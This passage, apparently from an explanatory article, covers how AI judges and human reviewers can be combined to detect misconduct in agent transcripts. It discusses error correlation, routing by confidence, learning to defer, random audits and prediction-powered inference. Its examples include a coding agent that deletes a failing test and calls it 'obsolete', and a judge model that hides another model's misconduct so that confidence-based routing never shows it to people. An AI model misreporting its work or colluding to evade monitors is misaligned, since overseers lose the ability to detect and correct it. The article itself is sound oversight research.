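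In the last row, Sonnet is so far ahead that people have little to add. Even the 7% is uncertain, since it comes from four of 58 questions.

### Shared errors

Two sources can each be quite accurate and still offer little to a combination if they fail on the same items. Had the committees' errors been independent of Sonnet's, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, just as they were overall. They were right on only about 37% of them. In general,

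$$\Omega = H(1 - A) - C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the two sources' errors, meaning the share of items that both get wrong minus the share that would be expected if their errors were independent. Independent errors would have given an opportunity of 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 87.0%. The overlap removed nine points from both figures.

Two models overlap more (the correlation of 0.60 mentioned earlier) than a model and the committees do (0.41). On the held-out items, a perfect chooser between the two models would score 74.9%, while one between a model and the committees would score 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. The committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

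If a team already has one good AI judge, a person is likely to offer more useful corrections than a second model, even when the person is less accurate. But the combination's ceiling is only three or four points higher with people than with a second model, and a second model is much cheaper than three people. The human raters were also lay people, and an expert who learned from the same textbooks as the model might share more of its errors.

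Other studies have found the same overlap among models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs from the same developer, which suggests that more accurate models won't necessarily be better checks on one another.

With several AI judges, correlation limits how much each additional one contributes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for $n$ equally accurate judges with average correlation $\rho$ gives the same answer:

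$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

As the number of judges $n$ grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.21, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran between two AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored shared errors.

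A vote can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this ceiling is a poor guide to what a real combination could achieve, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer almost 99% of the time.

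Building the judge differently doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels, but the data could not distinguish between them. If the labels are partly at fault, the judges were right in some of the cases counted as shared errors.

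### Weighing verdicts by their odds

A team can count every verdict instead of picking one, and give more weight to the more reliable source. Suppose an AI judge that is right 80% of the time flags a transcript as containing a violation, and an expert reviewer who is right 70% of the time finds no violation. Suppose also that the transcript was equally likely to contain a violation or not before either verdict, that the judge and the reviewer make independent errors, and that each is as reliable on violations as on harmless transcripts.

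The judge says "violation" for 80% of real violations and 20% of harmless transcripts, so its verdict multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The expert says "none" for 30% of real violations and 70% of harmless transcripts, so that verdict multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The odds started at 1 to 1 and end at

$$1 \times 4 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = \tfrac{12}{7},$$

which is a probability of 12/19, or 63%.

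Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The judge contributes ln 4 = +1.39 and the expert contributes ln(3/7) = −0.85, for a total of +0.54 in favour of a violation. Each source's vote is therefore weighted by the logarithm of its odds of being right.

A second expert who is also right 70% of the time and independently says "none" contributes another −0.85. The total falls to −0.31 and the probability of a violation to 42%, so the team now clears the transcript. But if the second expert copied the first, the second verdict adds no information and the probability stays at 63%. A team that mistook the copy for an independent opinion would wrongly clear the transcript. A verdict from a reviewer who has skimmed a colleague's notes adds some information, but less than an independent verdict would.

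The starting odds also matter. If only one transcript in ten contains a violation, the original pair of verdicts gives a 16% probability of a violation instead of 63%.

With even starting odds and only these two sources, the weighted verdict always matches the judge's, because the judge's vote of 1.39 outweighs the expert's 0.85. The combination is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as the judge alone. A perfect chooser, which always picked the correct verdict when the two disagreed, would be right 94% of the time, because both sources are wrong on only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of transcripts. A rule that uses only the two verdicts cannot gain any of those 14 extra percentage points.

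Adding reviewers helps, but the gain is small for the time it takes. If two independent experts overrule the judge only when they agree with each other, accuracy rises to 82.6%.

The expert's confidence may help more. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she says she is sure. Her vote on those transcripts then has a weight of 2.20 and overrules the judge's, while the judge's vote still decides the rest. This works only if she is right more often when she is sure than when she is not.

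### Tests with people and real experts

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a more elaborate version of this weighting. They had 145 non-experts identify objects in 4,800 distorted images and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images. The statistical model assumes that each answer comes from hidden scores for the possible labels, and that two sources' scores may be correlated. It learns the correlation and each source's reliability from images with known labels, then computes the most probable label for new images.

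Steyvers and colleagues used a demanding test of complementarity, in which a person and a network together had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Mixed pairs often passed, but only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. The estimated correlation between errors was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks. Even if the person's and the network's errors had been completely uncorrelated, a large enough gap in accuracy would have removed the mixed pair's advantage.

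Confidence ratings from both the people and the networks improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, the full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the human ratings and 70.1% without the networks' scores. The networks' scores may have helped more because they covered every possible label, while people rated only the label they had chosen.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a simpler method on real experts. Their data came from 171 neuroscientists, who each saw three pairs of research abstracts. In each pair, one abstract was genuine and the other had altered results. The experts picked the one they thought was genuine and rated their confidence on a slider. Three versions of Meta's Llama 2 did the same task. Each model picked the abstract whose wording it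 scored as more predictable, and the difference between the two scores served as its confidence.

The method adds up the verdicts as weighted votes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the first abstract is genuine. Each $x$ is a source's confidence, positive if it chose the first abstract and negative if it chose the second. The weights $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ for human and machine come from pairs with known answers, and a more reliable source gets a larger weight.

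The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. Adding an expert to a model also helped more than adding another model. When Yáñez and colleagues counted only each source's choice and ignored its confidence, teams with an expert no longer had a reliable advantage. The invented case would lead one to expect this, since a fixed vote from the weaker of two sources can't overrule the stronger. They also chose favourable conditions, leaving out the best models and using abstracts on which the gap between experts and models was small, because a far superior partner may leave nothing for the other to add.

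The largest test comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. Each physician or model ranked up to five diagnoses. The top diagnosis scored one point, the next half a point, the next a third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases, then added up the results for each diagnosis.

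Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding a single physician improved all five. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians had included it in 55% to 65%. A pair of models was more likely to agree on the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were.

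Zöller and colleagues consider the improvement an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the gain could well be even smaller with current models.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a less encouraging result from a trial in which clinicians worked with the AI directly. The 70 clinicians diagnosed cases either with traditional resources or with a system that combined their assessment and the AI's into a written synthesis. They scored 75% with traditional resources. With the synthesis, they scored 82% when they gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the combined workflows was not statistically significant, so the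 trial doesn't show that adding clinicians lowered the AI's score. The clinicians clearly improved with the synthesis, but there is no sign that the combination beat the AI alone.

### Combining verdicts without an answer key

Each of these studies had known correct answers. The images had labels, one of the abstracts was the published one, and a panel had vetted the diagnoses. The researchers needed those answers to set the weights as well as to score the results. A software team may never find out whether its agent meant to deceive anyone, so it can't easily measure how often its judge is right.

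Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. For alignment, these could be transcripts from models with deliberately trained behaviours, as in *AuditBench*, or cases that someone has investigated at length. A very small set isn't enough, because if 100 trusted examples showed an opportunity of 13%, the true figure could plausibly be between about 7% and 21%. Judge weights estimated from deliberately trained behaviours may also fail on misconduct that arises naturally, especially if a developer has trained the model to satisfy one of those judges.

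Teams often treat their experts' verdicts as the reference labels. This is reasonable for checking an AI judge, but it makes complementarity impossible to detect. If the expert is right by definition, the expert's risk is zero and no combination can do better. To find out whether a judge and an expert together beat the expert alone, a team needs labels from a better source than the expert's ordinary review.

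The form of the answers may also partly explain the medical result. Physicians and models could choose from tens of thousands of disorders, so their wrong answers tended to differ from one another while their correct answers matched. A yes-or-no verdict on misconduct has only one wrong answer, so all reviewers who make a mistake agree with each other. Asking reviewers to name the violation and the step where it happened might restore some of this advantage, though none of these studies tested that.

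When verdicts are yes-or-no, either the judge or the engineer is right whenever they disagree, so the rate of disagreement equals the opportunity plus the risk. The better of the two is right in at least half of the disagreements, so the opportunity is at most half of that rate. If they disagree on 10 transcripts out of 100, even a perfect chooser could beat the better of them by no more than five percentage points. The team can calculate this limit without knowing any of the correct answers.

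Investigating those 10 transcripts thoroughly would show how many of the disagreements were opportunities and how many were risks. It would not show whether the judge and the engineer agreed on a wrong verdict in any of the other 90. In the data from Shi and colleagues, both sides were wrong on 22% of the items, and choosing between their answers could not have corrected those errors.

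## Can a system tell when to ask the human?

When an AI judge and a reviewer disagree, a routing rule has to pick a side before anyone knows the right answer. Most rules go by the judge's confidence, on the assumption that a judge is wrong more often when it is unsure. A common version works like this:

1. Run the judge many times on the same item, since its verdicts can vary.
2. Take the most common verdict as the judge's answer.
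3. Use the share of runs that gave this verdict as the confidence. If 31 runs out of 50 call a transcript fine, the verdict is "fine" and the confidence is 0.62.
4. Choose a threshold using items with known answers that play no part in the final test.
5. On new items, accept the judge's verdict if its confidence is above the threshold, and send the rest to people.

Step 4 needs separate data because anyone who tries fifty thresholds on the same items will find one that looks good partly by luck.

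Only the items sent to people can change the result, so the gain over the judge alone is

$$\text{gain} = s\,(h_s - a_s),$$

where $s$ is the share of items sent to people, and $h_s$ and $a_s$ are the human's and the AI's accuracy on those items. People can therefore be worse than the judge overall and still help, provided they are better on the items they receive.

### A success with factual sentences

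Jain and colleagues used this method to check the 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro they had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and rate each claim. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs that failed a format check, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. Lay raters had checked every sentence, so the researchers could calculate what each threshold would have produced. They chose a threshold of 0.62, which sends 280 sentences to people.

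The first row of the table follows from the published figures in the other two.

| Sentences | AI judge | Majority of lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 | 92% | 82% |
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the judge on them. The overall gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. About 30 more sentences get the right verdict, a statistically significant improvement.

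The judge's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the rest, while the raters' was only 11 points lower. If the raters' accuracy had dropped as much as the judge's, routing those sentences to them would have lowered the score.

The result probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. They call this a key limitation. Two other results suggest that the gain isn't just luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the judge alone, and in a later round, with new ratings from a more practised pool of raters, the 0.62 threshold gave 90.3%. But that round reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so nobody has tested the threshold on new material.

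The method also needs a lot of human work. Sending 14.6% of the software team's 50,000 transcripts to its engineers would give them 7,300 to review, and they have time for 500. If they review only those 500, or 1% of the total, routing can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the judge is wrong and the engineers are right about every one of them.

### Weaker results on other tasks

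*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested rules for when to route items to humans, using 1,586 of its items. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and gave a confidence rating with each answer. The researchers averaged the ratings for the answers that matched the majority and rescaled the result. They used 40% of the items to set thresholds for each group of tasks. On the remaining 952 items, the best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

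That gain of 0.4 points is a net improvement of four items, made up of three factual questions that need a web search and one science question. On all three sets of deception transcripts, the routed system scored exactly the same as the AI alone.

The researchers describe the study as underpowered. They estimate that if routing really adds 0.4 points, a study like this one would have only a 5.4% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points. There wasn't much to gain in any case, since people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI led the lay majority by 19 points.

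Shi and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks with more room for human corrections, and tried many more versions of the method. They used four measures of confidence:

- the model's own statement of its confidence
- agreement across five answers
- two measures of how widely the answers were spread.

They used each measure raw or rescaled and tested up to three rules with it. One rule picked whichever side was more confident, another used a threshold on the model's confidence, and the third used statistical predictions of whether each side was right. The combinations of dataset, measure, rescaling and pairing of model with raters came to 260 configurations, and the raters had AI assistance in half of them.

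For each configuration, the researchers used the rule that did best on the test items, an advantage a real team wouldn't have because it would need to choose a rule in advance. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Their pooled results look better than this. When the answer came from whichever was more confident, Claude Sonnet or the unassisted committee, accuracy over all 3,163 test questions was 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone, a statistically significant gain. The pooled figure gives most weight to the largest dataset, 1,227 questions about cultures, on which routing gained 1.5 points. It also compares routing with Sonnet even on tasks where people were better. On whether a household robot should refuse a task, routing scored 79.3%, one point above Sonnet, but asking the committees every time would have scored 84.7%.

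All three studies found a gain on only one kind of task, factual questions that people can look up. In Shi and colleagues' data, routing between Sonnet and the committees raised accuracy on these questions from 81.2% to 86.2%. With Google's Gemini, which was already 89.2% accurate, routing added at most 0.4 points. Rishub Jain co-wrote all three studies, so the disappointing results come partly from someone who had reported the success. But the evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers.

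### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is well calibrated if the judge is right about 80% of the time when its score is 80%. It discriminates well if right verdicts tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated without discriminating well.

Two hypothetical judges are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 80 of 100 transcripts. Judge A reports 80% confidence on every transcript. Judge B reports 90% confidence on 60 transcripts and is right on 54 of them, and reports 65% on the other 40 and is right on 26.

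Suppose an engineer is right 75% of the time on any batch of transcripts. Judge A's scores are all the same, so the team can only send her every transcript or a random selection. Sending everything lowers accuracy to 75%, and sending a random selection also lowers it. With judge B, the team can send her the 40 uncertain transcripts. She gets 30 of them right, compared with the judge's 26, and the total rises to 84.

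AUROC measures this difference as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Judge A's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, and judge B's is 0.69. The real models that Shi and colleagues tested scored close to judge B, with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Agreement among the three human raters predicted less well whether the committee was right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

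*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared 39 ways of computing GPT-5-mini's confidence and found that they worked far worse on deception than on a mix of tasks. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the 191 mixed items, but all 39 were close to 0.50, or chance, on 306 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants. The model judged 76.8% of those transcripts correctly, but its confidence gave practically no indication of which ones.

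Rescaling the scores can't fix this. One of the 39 measures, the share of runs that agreed with the majority, had an average gap of 0.255 between confidence and accuracy. Platt scaling, a standard correction that passes every score through the same S-shaped curve, reduced the gap to 0.052. But the AUROC stayed at 0.514, because the curve changes the scores without changing their order, and only the order affects which cases a threshold can separate.

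Two details weaken the finding somewhat. Many of the 39 measures need individual runs, which were available for only 30 of the 306 transcripts. However, the one score available for every transcript was also at chance, with an AUROC of 0.509. The doubtful labels on failed sabotage attempts may also have pulled the measured AUROC towards 0.5, even if the underlying confidence is informative.

Calibration matters when a rule compares the judge's confidence with a person's, because the two numbers need a common scale, and when one threshold covers several kinds of task. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling reduced the average calibration gap to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all tasks combined, but left gaps of 0.14 to 0.18 within individual tasks. A team that routes only coding transcripts would face the larger error.

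A rule fitted to a weak signal may send people almost no questions. When the researchers paired Gemini with the committees, the threshold rule sent people only 54 of 3,163 questions. The statistical rule sent them none, so it missed all 418 questions on which the committees could have corrected the model. If the AI is slightly better on average and nothing reveals its mistakes, always choosing the AI is the most accurate policy available, so this result isn't necessarily a fault in the fitting.

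### When the judge is confidently wrong

Suppose the coding agent that deleted the failing test writes in its closing message that it "removed an obsolete test". The judge accepts this and calls the transcript fine. If the judge makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, its confidence is 100%, so no threshold will send the transcript to an engineer, and more runs would only repeat the mistake.

The robot tasks contain many such cases. On tasks that a robot should have refused, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. The rule that picked the more confident side kept the AI's verdict in a tie, so even three raters who all said "refuse" could not overrule it. The rule therefore discarded 39 human corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

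Confident errors were common even in the successful case. The judge built by Jain and colleagues was wrong on about 236 sentences, about 111 of which were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 or so, more than half of the judge's errors, were above the confidence threshold, so a system that worked this way in practice would never have shown them to anyone. Sending more sentences to people wouldn't have been a good solution, because people were less accurate than the judge on the confident sentences as a whole.

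The opposite failure also occurs, when the judge is unsure about an item that people find even harder. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among those that only one side got right, people were right on 33 of the 50 questions about cultures, but Sonnet was right on 17 of the 28 reasoning puzzles. The same level of doubt therefore justified asking people only on the questions about cultures.

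### Learning to defer

A rule that sends a case to the reviewer when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's errors. Learning to defer, a machine learning approach, trains the routing rule on the errors of both the judge and the reviewer. Jain and colleagues trace it to *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

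The training data are items that both the AI and a person have judged and whose right answers are known. The rule sets $z_i = 1$ if it sends item $i$ to the person and $z_i = 0$ if it keeps the AI's verdict. Training then aims to minimise the share of final verdicts that are wrong:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-z_i)\,e_i^{\text{AI}} + z_i\,e_i^{\text{human}}\Big]$$

Here each $e$ is 1 if that party is wrong on the item and 0 if it is right. The best possible rule sends an item to the person whenever

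$$P(\text{human right} \mid \text{item}) > P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{item}).$$

This rule handles both failures described above. If the judge is 60% likely to be right about a puzzle and people are 40% likely, the rule keeps the judge's verdict despite its low confidence. If the judge is 90% likely to spot a manipulative request and people are 95% likely, the rule sends the request to people even though the judge is confident.

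An error count changes in whole-number steps, so it is hard to minimise by the gradual adjustments used in machine learning. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. The method is called "consistent" if minimising the substitute leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Deciding when to ask requires an estimate of how likely the person is to be right, which is difficult to make in practice. Shi and colleagues trained one model to predict whether lay raters would answer correctly, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.61. People's accuracy also changes over time. Individual lay raters in the fact-checking study were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last, so a system using a rule fitted to the first round would have asked them too rarely by the last. An engineering team has the same problem whenever someone joins or leaves, and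 it will rarely have hundreds of transcripts that each engineer has judged and someone else has verified.

### Looking for a better signal

Shi and colleagues tested several alternatives to the usual confidence scores on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internal workings are open to researchers.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it finishes its answer to predict whether the answer is right. These numbers may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in the text. The researchers also trained a confidence estimator, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to predict from the question, the model's reasoning and its answer whether the answer matches the reference label. Their last method, which is the closest to learning to defer, uses the model's internal state after the question but before any answer to predict whether a person or the model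 is the better choice. It was trained on 794 questions that both had answered.

The table shows the tasks nearest to alignment judgement. All the figures are accuracies in per cent, and the committees worked without AI help.

| Task | Qwen alone | Committee alone | Probe | Trained estimator | Trained on both sides' errors | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply a user preferred | 41.0 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 62.1 |
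| Whether an agent's conduct is suspicious | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 83.8 |
| Whether a message is deceptive | 36.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Whether a robot should refuse | 76.9 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 90.8 |

No method beat the better single source in every row, and the gains were small. On deceptive messages, the probe got three more of the 371 questions right than the committees. The rule trained on both sides' errors sent 95.8% of all questions to people, so its scores mostly reflect human performance. That may have been sensible with a model as weak as Qwen, which was right on only 7.9% of the factual questions that need a web search.

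The most interesting result on confident errors comes from the trained estimator. In a separate test with transcripts from SHADE-Arena, Qwen gave five identical answers on 62% of items. Agreement between answers was therefore a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.56, while the estimator reached 0.67. The estimator's advantage was statistically significant over the two deception datasets in that test (0.73 against 0.62). It also needed only one answer instead of five.

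A better signal may also exist. The researchers scored each answer by whether the model had been right on its four other attempts at the same item, which nobody could know in practice. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.90 on SHADE-Arena, so the model tends to fail on the same transcripts each time, and something about those transcripts might predict the failures. But the estimator got much worse when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from its input. Both the probe and the estimator also need access to a model's internals or weights, which few outside evaluators have for the leading commercial models.

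#### Routing by the content of the question

A system could assign questions by subject rather than by confidence. The disagreements reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggest some obvious rules, such as having people judge social manipulation and the AI judge hidden sabotage. Shi and colleagues put these patterns in a prompt and had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it.

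Averaged over eight datasets, content routing scored 1.1 points below the AI alone and 3.3 points above people alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. On deceptive messages, it scored 4.6 points above the AI but 7.0 points below people. The patterns found in the earlier study did not carry over well to new tasks. The router also applied its own rules inconsistently. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical procedure when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

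Routing by content and routing by confidence catch partly different errors. With Sonnet, the content router without worked examples caught 191 human corrections that agreement between answers had missed, and missed 26 that agreement had caught. It also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong human ones than the agreement score did. On the deception and robot tasks, which are the most relevant to safety, the agreement score and both versions of the content router all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other tasks.

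#### Disagreement between judges

The system could also send an item to a person when a second AI judge, Gemini, disagrees with Sonnet. This could catch an error that Sonnet repeats in every run, provided Gemini doesn't make the same one.

None of the three studies tested this rule, but the figures from Shi and colleagues give an idea of its limits. Gemini was right on only about a quarter of the test questions that Sonnet got wrong. If the same proportion held for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong judges always agree, the rule would miss about three quarters of Sonnet's errors. Disagreement may work better on questions with many possible answers, or with judges that come from unrelated developers or use different tools, but a team would have to measure that on its own transcripts.

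### Random checks of confident verdicts

Every trigger described so far can miss an entire class of errors. A simple safeguard is to have people review a random sample of the transcripts on which the judge was confident. None of the three studies tested such checks as part of a routing system, so the case for them is based on arithmetic.

Suppose the software team uses 400 of its 500 readings for uncertain verdicts and 100 for a random sample of confident ones. If the judge is wrong on 3% of its confident verdicts, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

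$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 95\%.$$

If the engineers recognise only 70% of the errors they read, their chance of finding one in the 100 randomly chosen verdicts falls to 88%, which is still good enough for discovering a common fault. The sample would probably miss a rarer fault. If the judge is wrong on 0.3% of its confident verdicts, the sample has only a 26% chance of containing an error, even though that rate would mean about 150 wrong verdicts among nearly 50,000.

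The readings correct few verdicts directly. They are useful mainly because finding one error can help find others of the same kind. An engineer who notices that the judge accepted the claim that the test was obsolete can search all 50,000 transcripts for deleted tests and have someone look at those again. The same random sample can also help estimate the judge's overall error rate.

When an engineer disagrees with one of the AI judge's confident verdicts, the team should investigate before reversing it. In the fact-checking study, on sentences where the judge's verdict was confident, the judge was right about 92% of the time and the lay majority 82%, so the judge was usually right when they disagreed. Expert reviewers might do better than the lay majority, but the team can't assume so.

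Random checks are also harder for a dishonest judge to evade. In confidence routing, the judge's output determines which transcripts people read. A judge model covering up another model's misconduct could keep a transcript away from the engineers by calling it fine in every run. It could not influence a random selection made by a separate program.

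## How can a few expert labels correct a large automated evaluation?

A team deciding whether to release a coding agent may only need to know how often it deceives its users. When the team calculates that rate from an AI judge's verdicts, false alarms and missed violations cancel out, so the rate is wrong only to the extent that one kind of error outnumbers the other. Experts can label a modest random sample of the judged transcripts to estimate this imbalance, and the team can then correct the rate without correcting every verdict.

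### Why the raw rate is biased

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it clears. If the true rate of violations is $\theta$, the judge will on average flag a share

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

If 8% of transcripts contain a violation, a judge with a sensitivity of 62.5% and a specificity of 98.9% flags about 6% of them all, with 5 points from real violations and 1 point from false alarms. If only 0.1% contain a violation, it flags about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. Its errors cancel only when the true rate is about 2.8%. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, which makes models look more alike than they are. A true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 6.

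Running the judge on more transcripts doesn't help, because the raw rate converges on the wrong number. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge grading 1,000 answers that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. For all but a few values of the true rate, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

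Raw rates are still common. Deng and colleagues give the safest model in their test a score of 92.65% ± 1.07, where 1.07 is the standard deviation over three runs. This doesn't account for systematic error by the judge or sampling error from the choice of 195 test conversations. If those were a random sample of everyday conversations, sampling error alone could add a margin of up to 3.7 points. People checked 300 verdicts, about 19 per model if spread evenly, which is too few to correct each model's score.

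### A worked correction

Suppose an AI judge flags 6% of 10,000 transcripts. Experts label a separate random sample of 400 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge labels the same 400.

| | Expert: violation | Expert: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violation** | 20 | 4 |
| **Judge: fine** | 12 | 364 |

The experts found violations in 32 transcripts (8%) and the judge in 24 (6%). On this sample the judge's rate is 2 points too low, so the team adds 2 points to the 6% from the large set and reports 8%.

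This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for studies that have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. With $f$ for the AI verdict and $y$ for the expert verdict (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{AI rate, large set}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)}_{\text{expert minus AI, random sample}}$$

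The second term estimates the judge's bias, whatever its cause, so the method needs no assumptions about how the judge works. The expert labels must be correct, and the items the experts label must be a random sample from the same source as the large set.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty in both terms:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0564}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.0396}{400}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points.}$$

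The 400 expert labels alone would give the same 8% with a margin of 2.7 points, because the expert verdicts have a variance of 0.0736. The difference between the expert and judge verdicts varies less, since it is zero on 384 of the 400 transcripts. Experts alone would need about 700 labels to reach a margin of 2.0 points, so using the judge saves about 300 expert labels.

If a poor judge adds more noise than information, it can make the estimate worse than one based on the expert labels alone. The remedy is to multiply every AI verdict by a weight $\lambda$, which shrinks towards zero for a useless judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the judge is biased. The best weight here is about 0.77, which narrows the margin only slightly, to 1.9 points.

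The same formula can estimate how many expert labels an evaluation needs. A margin of 1 point would take about 1,940 labels with the judge and about 2,830 without it, so high precision requires many labels even with the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for such calculations, though its case studies come from biology and medicine.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

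An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the first equation in this section for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the worked case, the judge flagged 20 of the 32 violations and cleared 364 of the 368 harmless transcripts, which gives the sensitivity of 62.5% and specificity of 98.9% used above. The corrected rate is again 8%. But the basic version of the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 2.8 points, slightly wider than if we ignored the judge. The margin is this wide because the sensitivity estimate depends on only 32 violations, and dividing by 0.61 magnifies its error.

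*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the older correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when the older correction beats expert labels alone, assuming unlimited AI verdicts. Under their condition, a judge that is equally good at recognising violations and harmless transcripts must be right about 85% of the time if the true violation rate is 50%, about 94% if it is 8%, and about 99% if it is 1%.

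They also tested seven recent judges on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. The strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether the correction helps depends heavily on the task.

### The limit on what a judge can save

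Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This holds however many AI verdicts the team collects. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each output is either acceptable or not, and the expert labels are correct.
- Experts label a plain random sample.
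- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the transcripts.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are acceptable.

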